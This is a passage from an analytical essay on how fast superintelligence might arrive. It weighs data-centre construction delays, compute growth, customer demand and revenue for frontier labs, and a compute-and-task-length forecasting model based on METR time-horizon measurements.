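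Later reports are slightly more cautious about size but agree that growth can continue. *AI in 2030* projects that the largest training run will use about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites forecasts that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 before energy, chips or data would stop it. That equals only three years of fivefold annual growth. The same report calculates that fivefold annual growth until 2030 would mean a 3,000-fold increase, so the 125-fold figure does not show that the full trend is feasible. It also lists as an evidence gap whether energy, chip production and spending can keep pace. These reports are not fully independent, because the safety report takes compute data from Epoch AI.

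### Bigger sites take longer

Lead time is the time from deciding to build a computing site to having a model trained there. In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Edelman and Ho argued that lead times grow with the size of the investment and would soon slow the growth in compute.

| Compute investment | What the lab has to arrange | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
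| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre and a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Pay for a major upgrade to a fab | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | Pay for a new fab | 4–5 years |

Nobody knows what a much larger model would earn, so investors are unlikely to put up a thousand times as much money at once. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, see how the resulting model sells, and then decide whether to fund the next one. But each increase takes longer to build than the last, so investors have to wait longer for the evidence they need to make each decision.

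Edelman and Ho estimate that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. This fits their table, in which a 10,000-fold increase in investment, from $30 million to $300 billion, adds four to five years. The estimate is rough, and elsewhere in the article they treat eight months as the main estimate and four months as plausible. If each tenfold increase adds a year, OpenAI's compute would reach a value of $1 trillion around 2035, rather than in 2030 as the earlier trend suggested.

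There are exceptions to these supply limits. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a site that size normally takes one to two years. Labs could also keep increasing the size of their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by moving compute from other work into training.

The slowdown had not appeared by 2026. OpenAI's capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. In May 2026 Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year, which would nearly triple OpenAI's capacity again. Edelman and Ho had measured OpenAI's spending on compute as growing about 2.2-fold a year, and in 2026 the company planned to triple that spending.

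This counts more against when they expect a slowdown than against why they expect one. Companies planned many of the sites that opened in 2026 a year or two earlier, when projects were smaller, so longer lead times should show up later. Some of the growth also required no construction by the lab, as when Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, from xAI. The argument's assumption about investors is weaker, because they have already financed sites years ahead of the revenue that is supposed to pay for them. OpenAI's forecast for 2027 does suggest a mild slowdown. The company expects "low double-digit" gigawatts, and 12 GW would mean growth of 2.5-fold a year from 2025.

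### The delays of autumn 2026

By the autumn, many sites were running late. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, describes shortages of skilled labour and equipment, and local opposition, even at projects backed by big technology companies. Goldman Sachs expected only 50% to 60% of planned capacity to come online. Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, adds slow grid connections, late gas turbines and permit problems to the list, and says top electricians were earning $750,000. According to one research firm he cites, developers had not yet started building half of the large projects announced for 2026. Companies that had never built a data centre were responsible for almost half of the planned American capacity.

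Local opposition gets the most attention. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) counts towns, cities and counties that have banned data centres temporarily (a moratorium) or permanently. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that opponents blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter. Some governments now act before any developer has proposed a site, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), and New York has a statewide moratorium on the largest new data centres.

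But the number of bans is a poor measure of lost capacity. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* describes a SemiAnalysis audit of 21 GW of projects in areas with moratoriums. The audit found that only about 2.3 GW was likely to be late, compared with 38 GW due to open in 2027. Most of the moratoriums didn't cover the project's site or permit, or came at the wrong time to affect it. Moratoriums are also likely to do little to slow projects already under way, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*.

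The audit left out a freeze on permits in Texas, which could matter much more. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, call a long freeze there the biggest risk to American data center construction. They found that builders had already started on about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due in the top 20 states in 2027. They forecast another 62.2 GW nationwide for 2028, most of it not yet started. Political opposition has therefore come too late to change 2027 much, but it could greatly reduce the capacity added in 2028.

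Developers have a strong incentive to find ways around these obstacles. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, estimate that opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, more than paying double for electricity would. This makes expensive on-site generators worth buying. Owners can also replace old chips with more efficient ones in buildings that already have power, so compute can grow without new sites.

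Analysts disagree about which input is now the scarcest. Morgan Stanley, in a report that Bryant cites, estimates that through 2028 American developers will have about a third less electricity than they would need to run all the chips the bank expects to be sold. SemiAnalysis thinks the shortage could move to chips as new sites open. Its evidence is stronger for 2027, because it has identified 40 campuses, totalling more than 24 GW, at an advanced stage of construction. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis is less optimistic about the longer run because of slower revenue growth at the labs, tighter financing and delays to 5.8 GW of American capacity.

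### Growing by taking a larger share

A lab's compute can grow faster than the world's total supply only while the lab can take a larger share from other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, cloud customers, and systems for tasks such as choosing which posts and adverts people see.

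Suppose the two labs start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

The labs' share of total compute would be 36% after two years, 47% after three and 84% after five. It would pass 100% during the sixth year, which is impossible. The labs would have to slow down earlier, because Google and Meta want compute for their own models and products. After that, the labs' compute could grow only as fast as the total. To keep quadrupling it every year, they would need the whole industry to more than double its capital spending annually, even with chips getting cheaper.

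*AI in 2030* estimated that the largest training runs each used only about 2.5% of the world's installed AI capacity while they were running. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and capacity grows 2.3-fold, each run's share almost doubles every year and reaches 26% in about three and a half years, or around 2029. If capacity triples every year, as it did in 2025, reaching 26% takes about six years. Training runs can therefore keep growing faster than the supply of chips for most of the decade, but not much longer.

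### A late project is not a halted trend

In the spring of 2026 many news outlets reported that about half of the American data centres due that year would be delayed or cancelled. Futurism's *Cancel Culture* (2026) added that 12 GW was due and only a third of it was under construction, according to the research firm Sightline Climate. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traces the claim to a Bloomberg article of 1 April and says other outlets exaggerated it.

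The phrase "delayed or cancelled" combines two very different outcomes in one number. A site that opens a year late still adds its capacity, but a cancelled site's capacity is lost unless somebody builds elsewhere. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 had been late, while Sightline's database held only nine cancellations. The world's stock of AI compute still roughly tripled in 2025.

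A halt would mean that total working compute had stopped growing. Even pessimistic forecasts are far from that. The investor Brad Gerstner guessed that the world would add only about 25 GW in 2027, half of what SemiAnalysis expects. But 25 GW is still 13 times OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

Counting every announced project as if it were already running is just as wrong. SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, lists 8.8 GW of contracted computing projects, much of it for OpenAI. In October 2026 it had only a fraction of that under construction and no data centre in operation.

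## Test whether anyone will pay for superintelligence

Investors lend to labs and buy their shares because they expect someone to pay for the next model. If nobody does, the money will run out, however many chips and power plants are available. Testing the demand premise means asking what a more capable system would do for each kind of buyer that a cheaper one wouldn't. Customers pay to get work done, labs want AI to do their research, and governments want an advantage over their rivals.

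### The case that buyers are missing

There are fairly clear reasons to want human-level AI, which could do dangerous jobs and drudgery or replace workers at lower cost. In *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, the philosopher Tanya de Villiers-Botha (2025) argues that these reasons may not apply to superintelligence. Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees each have mental abilities that suit the lives they lead, and an extra ability can be a burden if it uses more energy or brings in more information to sort through. On this view, intelligence has many dimensions, and more of it helps only if it is the kind the task needs.

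De Villiers-Botha then argues that enthusiasts face a dilemma. A system with every mental ability at the highest level might solve any problem that has a solution. But nobody knows how to build one, and it would need so much computing power and time that its answers could come too late for a problem such as climate change. A more limited system could answer in time, but its makers might leave out an ability that the solution turns out to require. Even a brilliant plan would also do little to solve many of the largest problems unless huge numbers of people acted against their short-term interests to carry it out.

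This argument is about superintelligence's value to humanity, and whether the hope of achieving it justifies risks such as faster climate change, which is a separate question from whether anyone would buy it. An investment bank might pay a fortune for slightly better trades than its competitors make, without expecting the system to end poverty. The dilemma also leaves out intermediate cases, because a system could far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work without having every possible ability. De Villiers-Botha doubts that fluency with language would turn into scientific creativity, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has weakened the case for that doubt, at least in mathematics. The point about cooperation is stronger, and a government that bought superintelligence to fix the climate might get much less for its money than it hoped.

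K. Eric Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that buyers want particular services, such as driving a car, caring for a patient or proving a theorem, and that none of these needs every ability AI could have. Meeting demand for new services does take a general ability to create them, but that can also be a service, made up of separate tools for designing, testing and updating AI products. Buyers would then have no practical need for a single self-improving agent, which would be harder to build and riskier to use. Separate components are also easier to trust, because developers can test each one alone and have independent systems check each other's work.

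Drexler's argument is about the form AI products will take and sets no limit on their ability. He expects the services to become superintelligent and to include developing better AI. He also thinks someone will build a general agent "unless actively prevented", because so many people want to. A set of services that together far exceeded the best humans at nearly all intellectual work would have much the same effects as a single superintelligent system. A lack of buyers for the single agent would therefore be little reason to expect superintelligence to arrive late.

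So far, labs have mostly sold general models, which customers apply to their own tasks. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the group behind the AI 2027 forecast, argues that generality makes AI easy to adopt, since a lawyer can consult it much as they would a paralegal. Generality also spreads the cost of training over more customers. A $280 billion run costs $280,000 per customer if a million specialists use the model, but only $2,800 if 100 million people from many trades do.

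The third argument for weak demand comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think adoption will be slow whatever the systems can do. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, divide the path from a new ability to its effects into four stages, each with its own speed limit. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* give software as an example:

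1. A lab develops a language model that can write code.
2. A company builds a product around it, such as a code editor.
3. Individuals learn to use the product and make simple apps.
4. People and institutions adapt more deeply, which in this case could lead to extremely personalised software.

The last stage can take the longest because it often needs new laws or agreement between organisations. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. Competition can also use up the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit can produce arguments faster, they may just produce more of them.

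Narayanan and Kapoor warn against confusing access with use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to a thinking model automatically. Many people had apparently gone without the better model because they had to select it themselves, rather than because they had no interest in extra intelligence.

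Legal responsibility could be a bigger obstacle for superintelligence than for today's assistants. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that Anthropic considers it unclear when an AI agent's actions legally bind the company using it. Anthropic also warns that human reviewers may not keep up with such systems, and that a severe accident could cost more than insurers can cover. A firm might pay for work that an employee can check but refuse to rely on work that nobody there understands. This problem is smaller where the work is easy to check, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can verify.

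The sceptic's case is that most buyers have ordinary problems, want particular services, adopt them slowly and will not accept responsibility for a system they can't check. This is a good case against rapid change across the whole economy, but Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect slow effects even if AI's abilities keep advancing rapidly. Anyone who cites them as evidence that superintelligence will arrive late must also argue that slow adoption will bring in too little revenue to pay for the next model.

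### How much revenue would be enough

A rough break-even calculation shows how much revenue that is:

sales needed per year = training cost ÷ (share of sales left after running costs × years on sale)

Suppose a lab keeps half of its revenue after paying for inference, and can sell the model for three years. To pay for the $280 billion run, it needs sales of 280 ÷ (0.5 × 3), or about $187 billion a year. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.95 billion. That is equivalent to about $68 billion a year.

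| Run, with no better methods | Cost of final run | Sales needed per year | Multiple of Anthropic's third-quarter rate | Sales needed if the final run is a tenth of research costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q = 100 | $69 billion | $46 billion | 0.7 | $460 billion |
| Worked example (Q = 400) | $280 billion | $187 billion | 2.8 | $1.9 trillion |
| Q = 10,000 | $6.9 trillion | $4.6 trillion | 68 | $46 trillion |

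Sales at Anthropic's third-quarter rate would more than cover the final run at Q = 100, but the whole research programme would need almost seven times that rate. At Q = 10,000, the final run alone would need sales worth about 4% of the world's annual output, and the whole programme more than a third. No plausible market is that big, so a run of that size would have to wait for better methods or cheaper chips. If algorithms became ten times more efficient, every dollar figure in the table would fall to a tenth.

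These figures are minimums, because sales also have to cover salaries and other costs. Assuming three years on sale is also generous, since labs often replace a model much sooner. If a model were on sale for only one year, the figures would triple.

### What customers are already buying

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times the $1.16 billion of a year earlier. By the end of September, more than 1,900 customers had each brought in at least $1 million over the previous 12 months, and about 250 of them at least $10 million. Together, those customers must have paid more than $4 billion.

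Usage-based sales, where customers pay for the amount of AI they use, made up 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue. They are better evidence of demand than flat monthly subscriptions, because customers who get nothing from extra use can save money by stopping it. But customers can also leave quickly, so these sales are weak evidence of demand in later years. Anthropic also spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships, or about 19 cents for each dollar of revenue, and this spending prompted some of the demand.

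AI sales can grow rapidly while adoption is slow. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) finds that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did, but that its use is concentrated in a few regions and a few kinds of task, as theirs was at this stage. A few thousand heavy users can therefore bring in billions while most firms hardly change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds the evidence mixed. AI has spread quickly without a visible effect on the whole economy. Firms may be slow to make use of it, or this may be the early part of a "J-curve", in which productivity stays flat while firms reorganise and rises afterwards.

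Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. By Mowshowitz's figures, revenue was 45% higher than in the second quarter. The figures also imply that revenue had grown nearly 150% the quarter before, from about $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion. Even 45% a quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year. At that pace, Anthropic would reach annualized revenue of $187 billion in about three quarters, while at 20% a quarter it would take nearly a year and a half.

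The cause of the slowdown matters more than its size. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic lost ground because customers disliked some of its models while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions concerns about how Fable handles customers' data, and claims that people use less AI in the third quarter. If customers went to OpenAI for a better model, the slowdown is evidence that they will pay for ability, but if they cut back on AI altogether, it supports the sceptic. Total revenue across the main labs would be a better test than one company's accounts, which can't show which of these happened.

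Shortages also suggest that customers want more AI than labs can supply. Franzen reports that Anthropic has at times sought more computing capacity than cloud companies would provide, and in the third quarter it paid extra to rent some at short notice. In August 2025 it introduced weekly limits on how much subscribers could use Claude. The limits are weaker evidence than the rentals, because subscribers who pay a flat fee have little reason to restrict their own use. Neither shows how much customers would buy at a higher price.

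Kan, Megalaa and colleagues found many tasks that were not worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2, but customers who refuse to pay today's price may accept a lower one. Suppose a report takes an employee an hour and costs the firm $40, while the AI's work costs $60. The firm will refuse to use the AI. If better methods cut the AI's cost to $6, the same firm will probably accept, even though it is no more interested in superintelligence than before. That $6 would have to include the cost of checking the report, which may not fall at all.

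### Labs can be their own buyers

A lab can benefit from a better model without selling it to anyone, by using it for its own research. If OpenAI spends half of its $50 billion compute budget for 2026 on research, a system that produced the same results with 20% less compute would save it $5 billion a year, and a head start on its competitors could be worth far more.

Narayanan and Kapoor saw GPT-5 as a sign that AI companies were reluctantly accepting that success would come from useful products and not from a race to superintelligence. Anthropic's stock-market filing a year later suggests otherwise. According to Mowshowitz, the core of its business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. The filing is good evidence that Anthropic wants AI that can improve AI, though a document meant to attract investors doesn't prove that the plan will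 work.

The limits on how fast AI can be adopted are also much weaker inside an AI lab. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the pace of adoption depends on the most aggressive users, and that the most important of these are AI labs, governments and the military. Labs face little regulation, know how to use their own models and can start using a model the day it is ready, whereas a hospital might need years to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even self-improving AI would face obstacles outside the lab that better design can't remove, though they accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does start improving itself.

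But a lab pays for its own demand with money from customers, shareholders and lenders, so a fall in sales would eventually reduce its research budget. Anthropic's existing compute contracts alone could, within three years, use up the $250 billion it had after its share sale. A lab's own demand can carry it through a period of poor sales and gives investors who believe a breakthrough is close a reason to keep paying, but it can't replace sales indefinitely.

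### Governments seeking an advantage

A government can pay for superintelligence from taxes, without selling anything. The United States spent about $257 billion in 2020 dollars on the Apollo programme, by the Planetary Society's estimate, which is close to the price of the $280 billion run. Rivalry with the Soviet Union was enough reason to fund it without a mass market for trips to the Moon.

The same motive could apply to superintelligence if a government thought it would give a decisive lead in codebreaking, weapons design or intelligence work. Much of the argument about slow adoption would then matter less. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in May 2026, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt the technology. A small government team could likewise use a powerful system long before most ministries had learned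 to work with it.

Actual purchases have been modest. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed $800 million in contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, less than 5% of what Anthropic alone earned in the third quarter of 2026. The contracts were for current AI, so they show that the military wants to use these companies' systems, but not that it would spend hundreds of billions on a new one.

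How much a government would pay for superintelligence depends partly on how long it expects the advantage to last. Kapoor and Narayanan think rival states can match the most advanced AI within months. If so, a government might decide that a short lead isn't worth the price, or that it has to keep paying to avoid falling behind, as states have done in arms races. Drexler's argument also applies here, since a military that wants better codebreaking can buy only that. But a rival's progress is a reason to buy more of every such service. A government that fears superintelligence could also restrict the labs instead of funding them.

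### Opinion polls and purchases

Polls suggest that most Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 63% said that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until scientists prove it safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Both organisations campaign for stricter rules on AI, so their choice of questions calls for some caution, but neither result was close.

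The 64% combines people who would never accept superintelligence with people who would accept a safe one, and some of the second group might well buy it. More importantly, a poll like this measures opinions about what society should do, while a purchase depends on what the buyer gets from the product today. An accountant might tell a pollster that nobody should ever build superintelligence, then pay for a better assistant because it gets the accounts finished by Friday. This isn't irrational, because cancelling one subscription would make the accountant's week harder without changing any lab's plans.

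Labs and governments also don't need most people to be willing buyers. Public opposition is more likely to work through politics, if it leads a government to restrict development or withhold public money. A ban could stop superintelligence even if millions of customers wanted it, so polls like these are better evidence about future laws than about future sales.

### The steps between an assistant and superintelligence

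Anthropic's revenue shows that customers will pay for help with coding, documents and other work they already understand. Enthusiasts sometimes treat such sales as proof of demand for superintelligence, but the sales don't show that customers would pay for much greater ability, especially if it cost ten times as much or nobody could check the results. Once a system handles a firm's invoices without mistakes, a more intelligent one can't improve the results. The extra ability has to make new work possible, and we can still only guess at the value of that work.

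People who don't want superintelligence may still buy the systems that lead to it, and sceptics can make the opposite error of assuming they won't. Customers rarely have to decide whether they want superintelligence. They are more likely to be offered a model that makes fewer mistakes than the last one, then one that can work unsupervised for a week, then one that can run a small project. Each model needs only enough buyers to persuade investors to fund the next. A lab could get close to superintelligence this way even if no customer ever asked for it.

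The sequence can still break if a new model costs far more than the previous one and does little extra that anyone values. Customers' choices are a useful sign when a lab releases a better, more expensive model alongside a cheaper one that already does the job. If most customers stay with the cheaper model even for their hardest work, the sceptic's claim that few will pay for superintelligence becomes much stronger. If they move their hardest work to the new model and leave routine tasks on the cheaper one, the lab may have enough revenue to continue, even though most of the work didn't need the improvement.

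## Work out how much delay a slowdown would cause

Scarce power, tighter credit and longer lead times could all slow the growth of compute. To find out how much later superintelligence would then arrive, divide the distance left by the speed of progress:

waiting time in years = ln(Q) ÷ *g*

*g* = ln(yearly growth in physical compute) + ln(yearly algorithmic gain)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and *g* is the yearly growth rate of effective compute. The formula uses logarithms because effective compute multiplies from year to year, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The formula applies only if Q is above 1 and increasing effective compute would be enough.

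### Waiting times at different growth rates

Suppose physical compute grows fourfold a year, and better methods add a 3.5-fold gain. Effective compute then grows 14-fold a year.

1. ln(4) is 1.39 and ln(3.5) is 1.25, so *g* is 2.64.
2. For Q = 100, ln(Q) is 4.61, and 4.61 ÷ 2.64 gives about 1.7 years.
3. For Q = 10,000, ln(Q) is 9.21, which gives about 3.5 years.

The first answer is easy to check. Effective compute is 14 times larger after one year and 196 times larger after two, so it passes 100 times during the second year. A common mistake is to divide by the growth factor instead of its logarithm. Dividing 4.61 by 14 gives a wait of four months, which is far too short.

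If the growth of physical compute slows to twofold a year, the length of the delay depends on what happens to algorithmic progress. That might continue at 3.5-fold a year if researchers mostly need time and good ideas. But they test ideas by running experiments, and a lab short of chips can run fewer of them. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, its rate also halves, which means a gain of about 1.9-fold a year.

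| Physical compute, per year | Algorithmic gain, per year | *g* | Wait at Q = 100 | Wait at Q = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.5-fold | 2.64 | 1.7 years | 3.5 years |
| 2-fold | 3.5-fold | 1.95 | 2.4 years | 4.7 years |
| 2-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.32 | 3.5 years | 7.0 years |

The delay is the wait with the slowdown minus the wait without it. It is between 0.6 and 1.7 years at Q = 100, and between 1.2 and 3.5 years at Q = 10,000.

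A slowdown that starts later causes less delay. If growth stays fast for two years and then halves, a lab reaches Q = 100 before the slowdown begins and is not delayed. For Q = 10,000, the first two years cover 5.28 of the 9.21 natural-log units needed, and the other 3.93 take three years at the halved rate. The total is 5 years instead of 3.5, a delay of a year and a half.

### How to get eighteen years

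The wait could be much longer if growth is slow enough. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes a scenario where Q is 100 and physical compute grows at a rate of 0.25 a year, or about 28%. Dividing 4.61, the natural log of 100, by 0.25 gives a wait of about 18 years.

Burtsev calls both values "scenario assumptions" and does not offer them as estimates of what superintelligence would need. Burtsev's Q compares the compute needed for superintelligence with the compute needed for AGI, whereas the Q in the table starts from the largest training runs of 2026. Adding 18 years to today's date therefore leaves out the time it takes to reach AGI. Burtsev's Q also already includes algorithmic progress, because better methods lower the compute requirement instead of adding to the growth rate.

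The 18-year figure is also based on the world having only just enough compute when AGI arrives. Burtsev also considers cases where it has more. With eight times as much compute as AGI needs, the remaining growth takes about 10 years. In the same scenario, the research takes almost 12 years to get from AGI to superintelligence, so hardware causes no delay. With twice as much as AGI needs, the growth takes nearly 16 years, and the shortage adds about four years to the research time.

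Growth of 28% a year would be a drastic slowdown from 2025, when the world's stock of AI compute tripled. If the stock kept tripling every year, a hundredfold increase would take 4.2 years, so most of the 18 years comes from the assumed growth rate rather than from Q.

### A model of compute and task length

The table presents two cases for the link between compute and algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead derives the link from a model of research and uses it to forecast time horizons, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

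METR pays professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to an AI's successes and failures to find the AI's time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed 50% or 80% of the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

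The model has two equations:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

In the first equation, *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is the gain from better algorithms, so *A* × *C* is effective compute. *F* is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation gives the speed of algorithmic progress, which depends on *E*, the compute that researchers use for experiments. A larger λ means extra experiments help more, and a larger β means new ideas get harder to find more quickly.

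Together with two facts about the past, the equations make the growth of time horizons proportional to the growth of compute:

1. Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β. If experiments grow at a steady rate, this settles down only when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. Algorithms then improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.
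2. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of a lab's research compute, both grow at the same rate. Effective compute then grows at (1 + λ/β) times that rate.
3. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and research compute both grew at steady rates. In this model, that requires *F* to be a power law, meaning that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same amount.
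4. The growth rate of time horizons is therefore a constant multiple of the growth rate of research compute. If one halves, so does the other.

The paper estimates that doubling training compute with the same algorithms makes the time horizon about 1.37 times as long (an exponent of 0.454). It also cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Multiplying 0.454 by 1 + 0.95 gives a combined exponent of about 0.89. With that exponent, time horizons double about every 7 months if research compute grows fourfold a year, which matches METR's original trend, and about every 14 months if it grows only twofold.

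### The test on Llama and Qwen

If *F* is a power law, models that share the same algorithms but differ in compute should fall on a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They fitted a single slope to all 30 data points but let each combination of family and benchmark have its own starting level. The fit had an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be perfect.

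The line flattened at the top, possibly because of how Meta trained Llama. Meta trained all three models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, on the same body of text, so the largest had relatively little data for its size. The researchers replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have trained an equally good model using the best mix of size and data. This raised R² to 0.949.

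The result is encouraging for the first equation, although two model families are a small sample. The time horizons were also rough, because the researchers inferred Qwen's from other benchmarks and measured Llama's on METR's tasks less carefully than METR usually does. More importantly, the test holds the algorithms fixed, so it can't show whether a shortage of compute slows the search for better ones. The claim that it does rests on the second equation, and much of the predicted delay depends on that claim.

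### Delays under OpenAI's forecast

Whitfill and colleagues projected OpenAI's future compute from the company's own spending forecast to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. They assumed that spending would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate after that, and that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep rising at its historical pace. On this projection, OpenAI's compute follows its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

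AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. It would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than the trend implies. This delay is longer because AI reaches 80% reliability on a task after it reaches 50%, so more of the progress has to happen after compute growth slows. Shorter tasks are delayed less because they require less progress after the slowdown. AI would complete one-week tasks with 50% reliability about two years later than on the old trend.

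These delays are sensitive to the shape of *F*. The researchers repeated the forecast with a curve that flattens as compute grows, which fitted the Llama and Qwen data slightly better (R² = 0.972). With this curve, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. The researchers describe the whole scenario as mainly illustrative.

The forecast is useful for judging how much a slowdown in compute would delay a given level of ability, but it is not a forecast of superintelligence. METR's tasks are mostly technical, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can score, and an AI could do a month of such work while remaining poor at much else.

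### What the model assumes away

In the second equation, compute is the only limit on research. The equation doesn't include the number or skill of researchers, human or AI. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own progress by improving algorithms without more hardware.

An appendix adds human researchers to the calculation, which changes the result only slightly. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI could increase the supply of research labour much faster than hiring does. Using the appendix's values, and starting from fourfold growth in compute, research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to fully offset the halving. That rate is implausible for a human workforce but may be possible for software that a lab can copy. The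 calculation assumes that labour can partly replace experiments, which may stop being true when compute is very scarce.

There are signs that AI labour already matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR found that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

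### Time horizons since the forecast

Time horizons have grown faster than the trend in the model. METR (2026) updated its estimates in January with a larger set of tasks. Time horizons doubled every 196 days over the whole period but every 131 days for models released since 2023, which is 1.5 times as fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 40% acceleration in time horizons to October 2024, around when labs began to release reasoning models.

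The recent gains surprised even people who follow the measure closely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the 50% horizon rose from about 5 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours with Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The long-run trend had implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about one working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

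A working month is about four working weeks, or two more doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI would reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability around the middle of 2027. That is well before the trend date of 2029 and before compute slows in the OpenAI scenario, so the predicted four-year delay would disappear. Longer tasks and higher reliability could still be delayed.

The acceleration also weakens the third step of the derivation, which depends on steady growth. Unless the growth rate of compute also rose by half, something other than compute must have sped up the growth of time horizons. A slowdown in compute might then cause less delay than the model predicts, or the boost from reasoning models might run out.

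The newest measurements are much less precise than the older ones. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long people would take to do them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times moved by less than 10%. That shift in horizons is only about 1.2 doublings, or four months at the recent pace.

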